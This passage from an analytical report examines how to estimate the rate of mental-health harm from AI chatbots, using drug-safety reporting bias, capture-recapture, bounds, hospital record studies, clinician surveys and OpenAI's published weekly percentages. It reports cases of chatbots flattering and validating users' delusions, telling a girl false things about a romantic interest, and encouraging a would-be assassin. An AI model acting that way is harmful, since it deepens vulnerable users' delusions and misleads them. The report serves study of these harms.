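Regulators therefore treat a high ratio as a signal, meaning a reason to investigate. One such signal concerned semaglutide, the diabetes and weight-loss drug sold as Ozempic and Wegovy. *Disproportionality Analysis From World Health Organization Data on Semaglutide, Liraglutide, and Suicidality* found in 2024 that suicidal thoughts were over-represented among the drug's reports, and called for urgent clarification. *Glucagon-like Peptide-1 Receptor Agonists and Suicidal Ideation* compared semaglutide with the related drug dulaglutide in European data, and found a reporting odds ratio of 2.05 for suicidal events. The reporting odds ratio uses odds instead of shares, and would be 3.9 for chatbot A.

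Studies of patients have not confirmed the signal. *Reporting patterns of suicide- and self-injury-related events involving liraglutide, semaglutide, and tirzepatide* cites a meta-analysis of 12 studies that found no significant difference in suicidal thoughts or suicides between people on this class of drugs and people on other obesity or diabetes medicines. The paper suggests that safety alerts may have made doctors and patients more likely to notice and report such events.

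Researchers call this *stimulated reporting*, and *Semaglutide and Panic Attacks* suggests how large it can be. Panic attacks appeared in 6.7 of every 10,000 semaglutide reports from 2018 to 2022 and in 42.0 of every 10,000 in 2023 and 2024, when a European review drew attention to the drug's psychiatric effects. The share did not rise for empagliflozin, a diabetes drug from another class. Before July 2023, semaglutide's adjusted ratios against two comparison drugs were 1.38 and 1.14, neither statistically distinguishable from 1. The authors think stimulated reporting explains this pattern better than a drug effect does.

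Chatbot records may contain a similar jump after August 2025, when Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI. If families have since become quicker to check a dead relative's ChatGPT history than one from a less famous chatbot, the ratio for ChatGPT would rise even if both products were equally safe. Disclosure can have the same effect as publicity. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures by AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, notes that companies with well-developed disclosure programmes become more visible in its data. It states that none of its counts estimates incidence, prevalence or the risk from a particular company.

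### Why one correction factor won't do

Analysts who knew the recording probability could divide the count by it. Drug safety researchers have measured it many times by monitoring patients closely and checking how many of the side effects they found had reached the reporting system. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) brought together 37 such studies from 12 countries. The median share of unreported side effects was 94%, and the middle half of the results lay between 82% and 98%. The table shows what these figures would mean for a drug with 100 reports.

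| Unreported share | Multiply reports by | Actual side effects |
|---|---|---|
| 82% | 5.6 | 556 |
| 94% | 16.7 | 1,667 |
| 98% | 50 | 5,000 |

The highest of these totals is nine times the lowest, even though the table ignores the more extreme half of the studies.

Knowing how severe a harm is doesn't narrow the range of possible reporting rates much. In general practice studies, 95% of all adverse drug reactions went unreported, compared with 80% of the more serious ones, but in hospital studies 95% of the more serious ones went unreported. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin detaches. Only 4% had been reported to the national programme. At one Australian centre, 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions had a report on file. Estimating the true number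 of cases from the reports would mean multiplying by 25 in the first setting and by 1.4 in the second, even though the illnesses were similar.

The difference probably has much to do with who reports. García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals*, note that their earlier review strongly linked under-reporting to health professionals' knowledge and attitudes. Drug reporting has trained staff, a standard form and a prescription that shows what the patient took. Reports of chatbot incidents usually come from journalists and volunteers, so the 94% figure may not apply to them.

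### Estimating missed cases from overlapping lists

*Capture-recapture* estimates the number of missing cases from the overlap between lists. Ecologists developed it to count animals. For example, they catch and mark some fish, release them, and see how many fish in a second catch are marked.

Suppose one list has 60 chatbot incidents, another has 40, and 12 appear on both. The first list contains 12 of the second list's 40 incidents, or 30%. If the second list is a fair sample of all incidents, the first list also contains 30% of all incidents, and the total would be 60 / 0.3 = 200. Together the lists name 88 different incidents (60 + 40 − 12), so the other 112 would be on neither list.

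The calculation assumes that an incident on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. Lists that draw on the same news stories break this assumption. Both tend to include a death reported in a national newspaper, and both miss a delusion that no journalist hears about. This makes the overlap too large and the estimate of total incidents too low. Other faults make it too high, as the table shows for an invented case with 200 true incidents.

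| Situation | Incidents on both lists | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| The lists are independent | 12 | 60 × 40 / 12 = 200 |
| Both draw on the same news stories | 30 | 60 × 40 / 30 = 80 |
| The lists are independent, but analysts recognise only half the matches | 6 | 60 × 40 / 6 = 400 |

The main trackers share much of their news coverage, so an estimate of total incidents from their overlap would probably be too low. But some matches would likely be missed, which would raise the estimate, because some entries don't name the person and trackers can give different dates for the same death. The two errors could partly cancel out, but nobody would know by how much. The method also can't count incidents that had no chance of reaching either list.

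The Human Line Project could supply a list that depends less on the news, but the direction of the error would still be unclear. Families who contact a support group may also be more willing to talk to journalists, which would increase the overlap between the lists, or they may have contacted the group because they wanted to avoid publicity, which would reduce it.

A statistical model can allow for some of these links if there are more lists. Zens and Sigman (2026), in *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route*, studied a United Nations record of 1,562 deadly incidents and 25,712 deaths from 2014 to 2025. They sorted its sources into international organisations, governments, charities and media. Their model allows for the possibility that newspapers repeat government press releases. It estimates that there were between 2,170 and 2,952 incidents,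 so the record contains 53% to 72% of them. The record contains a larger share of the deaths, 62% to 81%, because incidents that killed more people were more likely to be reported.

The result depends on the model's assumptions and on how consistently the compilers noted every source for an incident. Still, the Mediterranean has very different kinds of observers, and a shipwreck is a distinct event. A comparable study of chatbots might combine records from coroners, hospitals, support groups and companies. It would need a lawful way to match records of the same person, and agreed criteria for which deaths or illnesses to include.

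### Reporting a range instead of a number

When no assumption about the missing cases seems safe, researchers can report the full range of rates that the data allow. Manski and Molinari (2020) did this in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, early in the pandemic, when few people had been tested. By 6 April 2020, Illinois had tested about 0.5% of its population. If anywhere from none to all of the other 99.5% might have been infected, the overall rate could be almost anything from 0% to 100%. *Evaluating Policies Early in a Pandemic* (2020) likewise describes such unrestricted bounds as essentially uninformative.

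Manski and Molinari then assumed that untested people were no more likely to be infected than tested people. This was probably true, because most places tested people who had symptoms or had been near an infected person. They also allowed for tests that missed infections. They could easily set a lower limit on the infection rate, but not a useful upper limit. The resulting range was 0.1% to 51.7% for Illinois, 0.8% to 64.5% for New York and 0.3% to 51.0% for Italy.

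The method worked better for severity. In Italy, 12.5% of people with confirmed infections had died. The true share among all infected people was lower because the count missed many milder infections. Manski and Molinari calculated that the true share was at most 8.6%. The same reasoning can apply to a list of chatbot incidents if the list includes nearly all the deaths but misses many of the milder harms. The share of listed harms that were fatal is then an upper limit on the share of all harms that are fatal.

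Suppose a company with a million chatbot users reviews 1,000 of them because someone has raised a concern about them, and finds that the chatbot harmed ten. Without any assumption about the other 999,000, the total number harmed could be anywhere from 10 to 999,010. If the other users were harmed no more often than the reviewed ones, the upper limit falls to 1% of a million, or 10,000.

An incident database can't support even this calculation, because it has no equivalent of a negative test. It lists people whom a chatbot allegedly harmed and leaves out users who came to no harm. If 71% of its entries are true cases, the same assumption implies only that chatbots harmed no more than 71% of all users.

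Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, propose using bounds of this kind with AI incident databases. They note that the range widens as the unreported share grows, but don't calculate a range. Ten true reported cases would mean 200 harms in total if 95% go unreported, 1,000 if 99% do and 10,000 if 99.9% do. Without a credible maximum for the unreported share, the range has no useful upper limit.

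Mengesha and colleagues rank estimates by the evidence behind them, from direct measurement, through combinations of partial sources, to expert opinion. Their rule is that if the range experts find plausible spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst should give no estimate and report that as the finding. The range for the company in the example, from ten to 10,000, is well past that limit. Reviewing 1,000 randomly chosen users would help far more than any assumption about the other users, since a random sample should resemble them.

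### An index of incidents relative to use

Changes in the amount of harm might be easier to measure than the amount itself. If a database always records 5% of harms, twice as many incidents means twice as many harms, even if nobody knows the percentage. In July 2026, *Underwriting the Agent Economy* published an index based on this idea. The company that made the index, which works on insurance for AI, wanted an equivalent of road deaths per mile driven.

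For incidents, they combined four series: generative AI cases in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, OpenAI's disclosures and Anthropic's disclosures. The disclosures cover things like banned accounts, content the companies removed, and reports to an American child protection centre. For usage, they combined user numbers for ChatGPT and Gemini, daily ChatGPT messages, the volume of text AI models processed, and business spending on AI models, which they counted twice. They set each series to 1 in 2023 where the data allowed and averaged the results.

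By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.77 and the usage index 19.26, which is growth of roughly 100% a year for incidents and 350% for use. Taken at face value, recorded incidents almost quadrupled, but their ratio to use fell to about 20% of its 2023 value (3.77 / 19.26).

The company tested the result by leaving out one or two series at a time, and the ratio fell in 44 of the 45 versions. The exception left out both the AI Incident Database and the lawsuits, the only two incident series with proper data for 2023, so the finding depends on having at least one of them. Counts in both can change with press coverage or lawyers' interest even if the amount of harm doesn't.

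The paper lists many other problems. There are only three yearly data points. The incident index mixes actual harms with allegations and with misuse that the companies stopped. A company that improves its detection will therefore appear to have more incidents. The lawsuits include copyright disputes, which have nothing to do with harm to users. In the usage measure, business spending grew 25-fold and counts double, although most of the incidents involve consumers.

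The most serious problem is that the recording probability may have changed over time. The authors suspect that growing under-reporting in the AI Incident Database outweighs the effect of greater public attention. If so, part of the fall in the ratio reflects missing incidents. In the extreme case, an 80% drop in the recording probability would produce the whole decline even if safety hadn't improved. For self-harm, however, the estimates by Mengesha and colleagues imply that the recording probability rose between 2024 and 2025, so a single index can't correct for both trends.

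The authors therefore call their conclusion directional rather than definitive, and they say the index does not measure the absolute level of risk. Their one comparison within a single company also shows a much smaller change. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold while daily ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio fell by about 12%. Better detection at OpenAI may have hidden a larger improvement, but the figures can't show whether it did.

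## What do clinical case reports and hospital records show?

Case reports and hospital records both include a doctor's diagnosis, which news reports usually lack, and hospitals also know how many people they treated.

### Two patients

A case report can show that something happens. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how patients use chatbots, accepts that case reports can also suggest a mechanism, such as flattering replies that reinforce a delusion, but argues that they can't establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

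*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes "Ms A", a 26-year-old medical professional with depression, anxiety and ADHD. She took an antidepressant and a stimulant, methylphenidate, and had never been psychotic or manic. After losing 36 hours of sleep while on call, she began using ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-4o. She asked it whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself. During another sleepless night, she gave it more details about him and urged it to use "magical realism energy".

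ChatGPT warned her that it could never replace her brother and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. But it also listed traces he had left online and told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging. As she became more convinced, it wrote: "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something." Several hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and believing that she could communicate with her brother and that ChatGPT was testing her.

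Her delusions disappeared with antipsychotic medication, and she went home after seven days. Three months later they returned, and she spent another three days in hospital.

| | First episode | Second episode |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep | 36 hours lost on call, then another sleepless night | Little sleep because of air travel |
| Stimulant | Taking methylphenidate | Taking it again |
| Antipsychotic | None | Stopped after she left hospital |
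| Chatbot | GPT-4o, which encouraged the delusion | GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate" |

The relapse is weak evidence that the chatbot caused her psychosis, because the lost sleep and the stimulant returned along with the chatbot use, and she had stopped the antipsychotic. Pierre and colleagues note that the second set of delusions arose largely without encouragement from ChatGPT, which suggests that its role may have been coincidental. But they conclude from the chat logs of the first episode that it clearly helped those delusions to form. These could both be true if lack of sleep and a stimulant would have made her psychotic anyway, and the chatbot shaped what she came to believe. Amandeep Jutla, a neuropsychiatrist at Columbia University who was not involved in the case, told Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* that the chatbot was unlikely to be the sole cause.

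The other patient was a 13-year-old girl whose parents took her to an emergency department in London. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) reports that she had spent a week with cold symptoms, total insomnia and spells of confusion. She had a slight fever and a fast heartbeat, believed she had special importance, and heard the voices of ancestors and politicians. Her parents had confiscated her phone and found thousands of messages exchanged with a chatbot over three months. The chatbot had told her, falsely, that someone she was attracted to returned her feelings. When she asked about past lives, its replies suggested that she had supernatural powers.

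This case also had other possible explanations. Doctors found no underlying physical disease, but Aquilina thinks the girl probably had a virus. The girl had also been consuming highly caffeinated energy drinks. She had a history of anxiety, low mood and suicidal thoughts, and mood disorders ran in her family. Her manic symptoms cleared up over three weeks of treatment. About two months after the emergency visit she became depressed, and doctors diagnosed bipolar disorder, which can cause mania and delusions in people who have never used a chatbot.

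The girl later recalled staying up for five hours at night to talk to the chatbot, so it may have harmed her by keeping her awake, whatever it said. But people who are becoming manic sleep less and talk more, so the long conversations could also have been an early symptom. They began nearly three months before she was obviously ill, which fits the first explanation better, but a slow onset would leave the same chat log. Aquilina concludes only that chatbots are an emerging risk for setting off or prolonging serious mental illness "in combination with other risk factors".

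*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* likewise treats the chatbot as one of several interacting factors in the London patient's drug-induced mania, not as the primary cause. In all three cases, we know about the drugs, the lost sleep or the earlier illness because doctors looked for them. Newspaper readers would often have learned only about the chatbot, since few of the articles that Chung and colleagues collected mentioned any other explanation.

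### Why a pile of case reports gives no rate

More case reports alone won't show how common AI-associated psychosis is, although Pierre and colleagues expect that an estimate should become possible as more cases emerge. A case is published only if a doctor learns about the chatbot, finds the case interesting enough to write up and persuades a journal to accept it. Pierre and colleagues present their case as among the first of its kind, and Aquilina believes hers is the first. Once such cases are familiar, they will be harder to publish, so the number of reports could fall while the number of patients rises. Like incident databases, journals leave out users who came to no harm.

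Reviews of case reports can also be mistaken for counts of patients. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* (Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin, 2026) refers to "35 clinical cases", but the 35 are publications. Case 1 describes one patient, Ms A, while others are a survey of 1,004 Chinese students, the study by Chung and colleagues of 36 people in the news, and a conceptual article about adolescents in general. The review labels each source by type and warns that opinion pieces are not equivalent to clinical evidence, but dividing 35 by a number of users would not give a meaningful rate of harm.

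### A search of Danish psychiatric notes

To get a rate, researchers have to start from a known group of patients. Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard (2026) did this in the Central Denmark Region, whose psychiatric services had contact with 53,974 patients between September 2022 and June 2025. They searched 10.7 million notes for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 alternative spellings. Two assessors read the 181 matching notes for signs that a chatbot might have contributed to a patient's symptoms, for example by reinforcing a delusion, supporting an obsession with calories or answering questions about suicide methods.

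| | Patients | Share of all patients |
|---|---|---|
| Treated by the service | 53,974 | 100% |
| Notes mention a chatbot | 126 | 0.23% |
| Possible harm from chatbot use | 38 | 0.070% |
| Possible harm, mainly delusions | 11 | 0.020% |

Six of the 38 patients mainly had suicidal thoughts or harmed themselves, and five had eating disorders. The rest were in smaller groups, such as those with mania, obsessions or anxiety. The notes also described 32 patients who used chatbots in apparently constructive ways, for example to understand their illness or feel less lonely, and 20 who used them for practical tasks.

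The researchers caution that the notes can't prove causation and that their figures don't measure how often such harm occurs. In Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard calls the cases "the tip of the iceberg" and attributes part of their increase to greater awareness among staff. He also argues that enough is known to call chatbots risky for people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show that patients who used chatbots did worse than similar patients who didn't, though treating chatbots as risky for these groups may still be a sensible precaution.

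### The Vanderbilt study and the four roles

The largest study so far, from Vanderbilt University Medical Center, is *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, *JAMA Psychiatry*, October 2026). The researchers searched the notes of 215,712 patients who received mental health care between December 2022 and April 2026. Raters judged that 28 of the 73 people described earlier had AI psychosis, or 0.013% of all 215,712 patients.

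Raters also sorted the 28 by the chatbot's role, using four categories that the psychiatrist John Torous and two co-authors had devised.

| Role of the chatbot | Meaning | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| Amplifier | Worsens existing symptoms by validating distorted ideas | 18 |
| Object | Becomes the focus of a delusion, for example that it is conscious | 6 |
| Catalyst | Sets off new symptoms in a previously healthy person | 3 |
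| Coauthor | Develops a harmful story with the user over many exchanges | 0 |
| None of these | | 1 |

In his interview with Harvard, Torous illustrated the coauthor role with the case of the British teenager who broke into Windsor Castle in 2021 intending to kill the Queen. Court records showed that a chatbot had supported his belief that he was an assassin and encouraged his plan. A rater needs to see how the conversation developed to recognise this role, and medical notes rarely include chat logs. The count of zero may therefore mean only that the notes lacked this detail.

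The categories also overlap. Ms A had never been psychotic before, so the chatbot could have been a catalyst. She had a long-standing tendency to "magical thinking", which would make it an amplifier. It also helped her build up the story about her brother, which made it a coauthor, and she believed it was testing her, which made it an object. The two raters agreed on the chatbot's role in 83.3% of cases, but nobody has validated the scheme clinically.

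The number of catalyst cases depends heavily on the definition. Torous's definition requires that a person have no history of psychotic illness, whereas Bergson and colleagues require that the person was healthy. Ms A meets the first condition but not the second. At Vanderbilt, 17 of the 28 patients were in their first psychotic episode, yet raters found only three catalyst cases. Much of the gap probably comes from other psychiatric problems, since 25 of the 28 had taken psychiatric medication, including at least 14 of the 17 first-episode patients. Some of those 14 might have counted as catalyst cases under Torous's definition, although others may have been developing psychosis before they turned to a chatbot.

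First episodes were much more common in this group (61%) than among patients whose chatbot use was neutral (18%) or whose delusions merely featured AI (29%). Bergson and colleagues infer that people in early psychosis may be especially vulnerable. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, suggested in Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) that this is because people who are starting to have strange experiences are "hungry for answers". But doctors may also ask more about recent behaviour when someone first becomes psychotic than when a patient with known schizophrenia relapses, which would explain some of the difference.

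Of the 28 cases, four appear in notes from the first 17 months or so, and 24 in notes from the next 23 months, after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. The monthly rate rose more than fourfold. GPT-4o became known for sycophancy, a tendency to flatter users and agree with them, and the increase fits the idea that it was more dangerous. But Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the number of Americans using chatbots each week grew about sevenfold between January 2024 and December 2025. Growth in use could therefore explain the whole increase, and Bergson and colleagues say their design can't establish a cause.

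### Comparing the two hospital figures

At first sight, chatbot harm was more than five times as common in the Danish records (0.070%) as at Vanderbilt (0.013%). But the Danish figure includes eating disorders, self-harm and other problems that the American study left out. Counting only delusions gives a much closer match:

| | Denmark | Vanderbilt | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published figure | 38 / 53,974 = 0.070% | 28 / 215,712 = 0.013% | 5.4 |
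| Delusions or psychosis only | 11 / 53,974 = 0.020% | 28 / 215,712 = 0.013% | 1.6 |

With so few cases, chance alone could account for the remaining difference. The comparison is still rough because the Danish search ended ten months earlier and used fewer search terms, and some of the Danish patients with mania may also have been psychotic. The similar results don't show that either is close to the truth, because both studies depend on what doctors chose to write down and could miss a similar share of cases.

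Both percentages use all mental health patients as the denominator, including people who never touched a chatbot. Bergson and colleagues describe their 0.013% as conditional on a diagnosis of psychosis, but only the 28 cases had to meet that condition. The 215,712 patients did not. Other denominators give very different results:

| Denominator | Patients | The 28 cases as a share |
|---|---|---|
| All mental health patients | 215,712 | 0.013% |
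| Patients with psychosis, if they were 5% of the total (invented) | 10,786 | 0.26% |
| Patients with psychosis and documented chatbot use | 45 | 62% |

The bottom row is the most relevant to a psychiatrist who wants to know how risky chatbots are for patients with psychosis, but its figure is misleading. Doctors have good reason to note that ChatGPT confirmed a patient's delusion, and little reason to note that another patient used it to find recipes. Suppose doctors documented every harmful case but only one in 20 patients with neutral use. The 17 neutral users would then represent 340, and the share harmed would be 28 / 368, or 7.6%. Nobody knows how much less often doctors actually document neutral use, so this risk can't be calculated from the study.

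### What never reaches the notes

A medical note mentions a chatbot only if somebody raises the subject and the doctor thinks it worth recording, and neither hospital system asked every patient. Clinics that do ask get very different results. In *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, Diel, Weber and colleagues (2026) asked consecutive new patients at a psychotherapy clinic in Essen, Germany, whether they had consulted a chatbot about their mental health. Of the 812 who answered, 30.1% had. *From Needs Assessment to Pre-Trial Specification* reports that 66.2% of 511 psychiatric outpatients in Hong Kong had used chatbots for emotional concerns.

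Only 0.23% of the Danish patients had notes that mentioned a chatbot for any purpose. The share in the German survey is about 130 times as high. Part of the gap must be real, because the German survey took place in late 2025 and early 2026, when more people used chatbots, and the clinics treated different kinds of patients. But even if only 3% of the Danish patients, or about 1,600 people, had used a chatbot, the use would appear in the notes of about one in 13 of them.

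Multiplying the 38 harmful cases by 13 would be wrong, however, because doctors are more likely to record chatbot use that worries them. The true number is close to 38 if they recorded nearly all harmful use, and close to 500 if they recorded it as rarely as any other use. Nothing in the notes helps to choose between these figures.

Many patients also keep their chatbot use to themselves. McBain, Cantor and colleagues surveyed 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21 for *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (2026). Among those who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, 63.3% had told nobody, and only 16.4% had told a trusted adult such as a parent, teacher or doctor. In the London case, the parents found the messages only because they took away their daughter's phone. *The Parallel Consultation* notes that in some cases patients tell their doctor that they use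 a chatbot but not what was said in the conversations.

The Vanderbilt preprint, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, called AI psychosis an "infrequent but real phenomenon". The records show that doctors do see patients whose psychosis appears to worsen with chatbot use, but they don't establish that this is infrequent, because they count only the cases doctors documented. Some of the 28 patients whose delusions featured AI but whose notes mentioned no chatbot use may never have been asked about it. If chatbots had harmed all 28, the figure would double to 0.026%, which still leaves out patients whose notes never mentioned AI.

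### Does the hospital figure agree with OpenAI's?

Bergson and colleagues write that their 0.013% "converges with" OpenAI's statement that 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The two sources measure different things:

| | Vanderbilt | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Population | People receiving mental health care at one American hospital | ChatGPT users worldwide |
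| Period | More than three years | One week |
| Outcome | Diagnosed psychosis that raters think a chatbot worsened | Possible signs of psychosis or mania in messages, whatever the cause |
| Who notices | A doctor who writes it down | Software that analyses conversations |

The numbers aren't especially close either, since 0.07% is more than five times the hospital's 0.013%. 0.01% is closer, but it is a share of messages, and one person can send thousands. We would expect psychosis to be much more common among psychiatric patients than among ChatGPT users in general, so if the two sources measured the same thing, the hospital's lower figure would be a sign that one of them was wrong.

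The Danish study shows how easily such a match can arise by chance. Its 38 patients make up 0.07% of the total, the same percentage OpenAI reported, but they include people with eating disorders and anxiety. Time periods can also change when figures are repeated, as when Becker's Behavioral Health's *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* (2026) gives OpenAI's weekly 0.07% as a monthly figure.

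### What clinicians report

In January 2026 The New York Times published the experiences of more than 100 therapists and psychiatrists. According to *Psychiatrists Increasingly Navigating How To Treat Problems Caused By AI Chatbots*, a summary of the article, more than 30 of them described dangerous emergencies such as psychosis or suicidal thoughts. Many also mentioned benefits, such as helping patients understand their diagnoses.

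About 30% of the clinicians who talked to the newspaper had seen such an emergency, but the share among all clinicians may be much lower, because those with a striking story have more reason to talk to a newspaper. Suppose a request reaches 10,000 clinicians, of whom 100 (1%) have seen an emergency. If 30% of those 100 reply but only 0.7% of the others do, the newspaper hears from 30 clinicians who have seen an emergency and about 70 who haven't, so a true share of 1% would look like 30%. The summary also doesn't give the number of patients these clinicians treated, so a rate per patient can't be calculated either.

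One of the clinicians did provide a denominator. Becker's Behavioral Health reports that a forensic psychiatrist in California evaluated about 30 people charged with violent felonies in a year, and that chatbots had intensified the delusions of two of them. That is about 7%, which may overstate the usual rate because the article would probably not have included a psychiatrist who had seen no such cases.

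The accounts also overlap with other records. One describes a healthcare professional on ADHD medication who, after two nights with a chatbot, believed her dead brother was communicating through digital footprints. She is almost certainly Ms A, who therefore appears in a case report, a literature review and the newspaper's survey of clinicians. In another, a Vanderbilt psychologist saw seven patients in one year whose delusions had escalated after long conversations with AI. Some or all of them may be among the 28 in the hospital's study.

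Psychiatric News reports that clinicians at Vanderbilt searched the records because they had noticed more patients with AI-related delusions. The rate there is therefore probably higher than at a typical hospital, both because there were more cases to find and because staff had begun to look for them. Torous, who treats psychosis in Boston, expected many such patients after reading the news, but they never came, and he considers catalyst cases very rare. We can't tell from either clinic's experience how common the problem is, since a rare condition can produce a cluster in one clinic and no cases in another.

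A broader survey reduces self-selection but still counts clinicians instead of patients. The American Psychological Association surveyed more than 1,200 psychologists, and Scientific American's *1 in 3 psychologists say their patients use AI* reports that 15% had patients who developed delusional thinking associated with AI. The Association's own phrase was "distorted thinking or delusions", which could include much milder problems. If every psychologist surveyed treated 50 patients, and each of the 15% had seen one such case, 0.3% of patients would be affected (15% / 50). That is 15 times the Danish figure for delusions, but it depends entirely on the invented caseload.

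The wording of a question can matter just as much. JMIR Publications' *The Society of Digital Psychiatry AI Psychosis Survey Results* (2026) describes a small survey in which 31 of 93 respondents answered yes when asked whether AI had influenced the beliefs or symptoms of a patient they had treated or knew of through a close colleague. The published summary makes a much weaker claim, that a third had encountered someone using AI "for mental-health purposes". Because respondents could count colleagues' cases, a single patient could account for several of the 31.

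## What do companies' chat data and surveys show?

Companies that run chatbots have access to the conversations, so they can count signs of trouble that doctors and journalists never hear about. They also know the total number of users and messages, so they can calculate how common those signs are. Surveys can also estimate rates, and people outside the companies can run them.

### OpenAI's weekly percentages

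OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives initial estimates of how many ChatGPT users active in a given week, and how many messages, show signs of distress.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% (possible signs) | 0.01% (possible signs) |
| Suicide | 0.15% (explicit indicators of potential planning or intent) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit indicators of thoughts or intent) |
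| Emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% (potentially heightened) | 0.03% (potentially heightened) |

The share of users is higher than the share of messages because one worrying message is enough to count a user, however many ordinary messages that person also sends. If the average user sends 28 messages a week, 10,000 users send 280,000 messages, of which 28 (0.01%) show signs of psychosis or mania. Seven users (0.07%) sent those 28 messages, an average of four each. The same calculation wouldn't work for suicide, because only the message figure includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan.

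ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* converted the percentages to 560,000 people with signs of psychosis or mania, 1.2 million with signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 1.2 million with heightened attachment. These total 2.96 million, but the number of different people is smaller because some users show more than one kind of sign.

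These figures measure distress that appears in conversations, not harm that ChatGPT caused. A man who was planning suicide before he opened the app counts towards the 0.15%, and so does a woman whom ChatGPT persuaded to call a crisis line. Someone who took a dangerous dose of medicine because of a false answer doesn't count. Only attachment involves the chatbot by definition, and it isn't always harmful. The percentages could rise if ChatGPT became safer and people trusted it more and so confided in it more often. Many of these users would be in distress even if they didn't use a chatbot, so the figures mean little without base rates for the general population.

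ChatGPT's replies bear more directly on harm, but here OpenAI published changes instead of rates. It estimated that an update to GPT-5 had reduced replies that fell short of its guidelines in conversations about suicide by 65%, compared with the August 2025 version. The share of replies that fell short could have dropped from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%, and nobody outside the company can tell which is closer.

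OpenAI reported that its new model met the company's guidelines 91% of the time in a test set of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. OpenAI chose conversations that were likely to go wrong, and it warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. The 9% failure rate therefore can't be applied to 1.2 million users to conclude that 108,000 people a week get a bad reply. The clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time, so what counts as a bad reply is also uncertain.

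### When most alarms are false

Software that searches for a rare condition can raise more false alarms than true ones. OpenAI acknowledges this in a footnote, comparing its system to a medical test for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

Two numbers determine how bad the problem is. *Sensitivity* is the share of true cases that the software flags, and *specificity* is the share of everyone else that it correctly leaves alone. Suppose that one user in 10,000 really shows signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, and that the software has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.95%. Among a million users, it would produce these results:

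| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users with real signs | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| All other users | 500 | 999,400 | 999,900 |
| Total | 590 | 999,410 | 1,000,000 |

The software flags 590 users, or about 0.06%, but the true figure is 0.01%. Only 90 of the 590 flags are correct, so the positive predictive value is 15%. The other 500 people might include a novelist writing a paranoid character, a daughter worried about her father's delusions, or someone with unusual religious beliefs.

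The invented software flags nearly the same share of users as OpenAI reported, but that doesn't mean 85% of OpenAI's cases are false. OpenAI has not published its system's sensitivity or specificity, and its post doesn't explain whether the 0.07% already allows for errors. If it is simply the share of users flagged, the true share depends on how accurate the software is:

| Sensitivity | Specificity | True share of users | Share of flags that are right |
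|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 0.14% | 100% |
| 90% | 99.99% | 0.067% | 86% |
| 90% | 99.95% | 0.022% | 29% |
| 90% | 99.93% | 0% | 0% |

Even with a specificity of 99.93%, false alarms alone would account for the whole 0.07%. Software that never raises a false alarm but misses half the true cases would produce a figure half the real one. OpenAI could narrow this range by having clinicians review a random sample of flagged conversations and a much larger random sample of the rest, and publishing the results.

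### From a week to a year

OpenAI's figures cover one week, whereas hospital and survey figures usually cover a year or more. Converting between them requires knowing how often the same people show signs again in later weeks.

Suppose for simplicity that the same people use ChatGPT every week, and that 0.07% of them show signs of psychosis or mania in any given week. The share who show signs at least once in a year is then between 0.07%, if the same people are affected every week, and 3.64% (52 × 0.07%), if different people are affected each week. In general, it is 3.64% divided by the average number of weeks in which an affected person shows signs.

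| Weeks with signs per affected person | Share of users over a year |
|---|---|
| 52 | 0.07% |
| 17 (about four months) | 0.21% |
| 4 | 0.91% |
| 1 | 3.64% |

For 800 million users, the yearly total could therefore be anywhere from 560,000 to 29 million people. The high end is unlikely because psychotic episodes usually last longer than a week, and the low end is unlikely because few people would mention their delusions to a chatbot in all 52 weeks. OpenAI could work out the true figure from its own records, at least for users with accounts, by counting each flagged person once.

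False alarms make the conversion harder. In the example with 90 correct flags and 500 false ones, suppose the 100 people with real signs are the same all year, but the false alarms affect 500 new people every week. After a year, the software has wrongly flagged 26,000 people and correctly flagged at most 100, so fewer than 0.4% of the people flagged are true cases. If the false alarms affect the same 500 people every week, the share is about 17%. A yearly count of flagged users could therefore be much less accurate than a weekly one.

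### No second measurement

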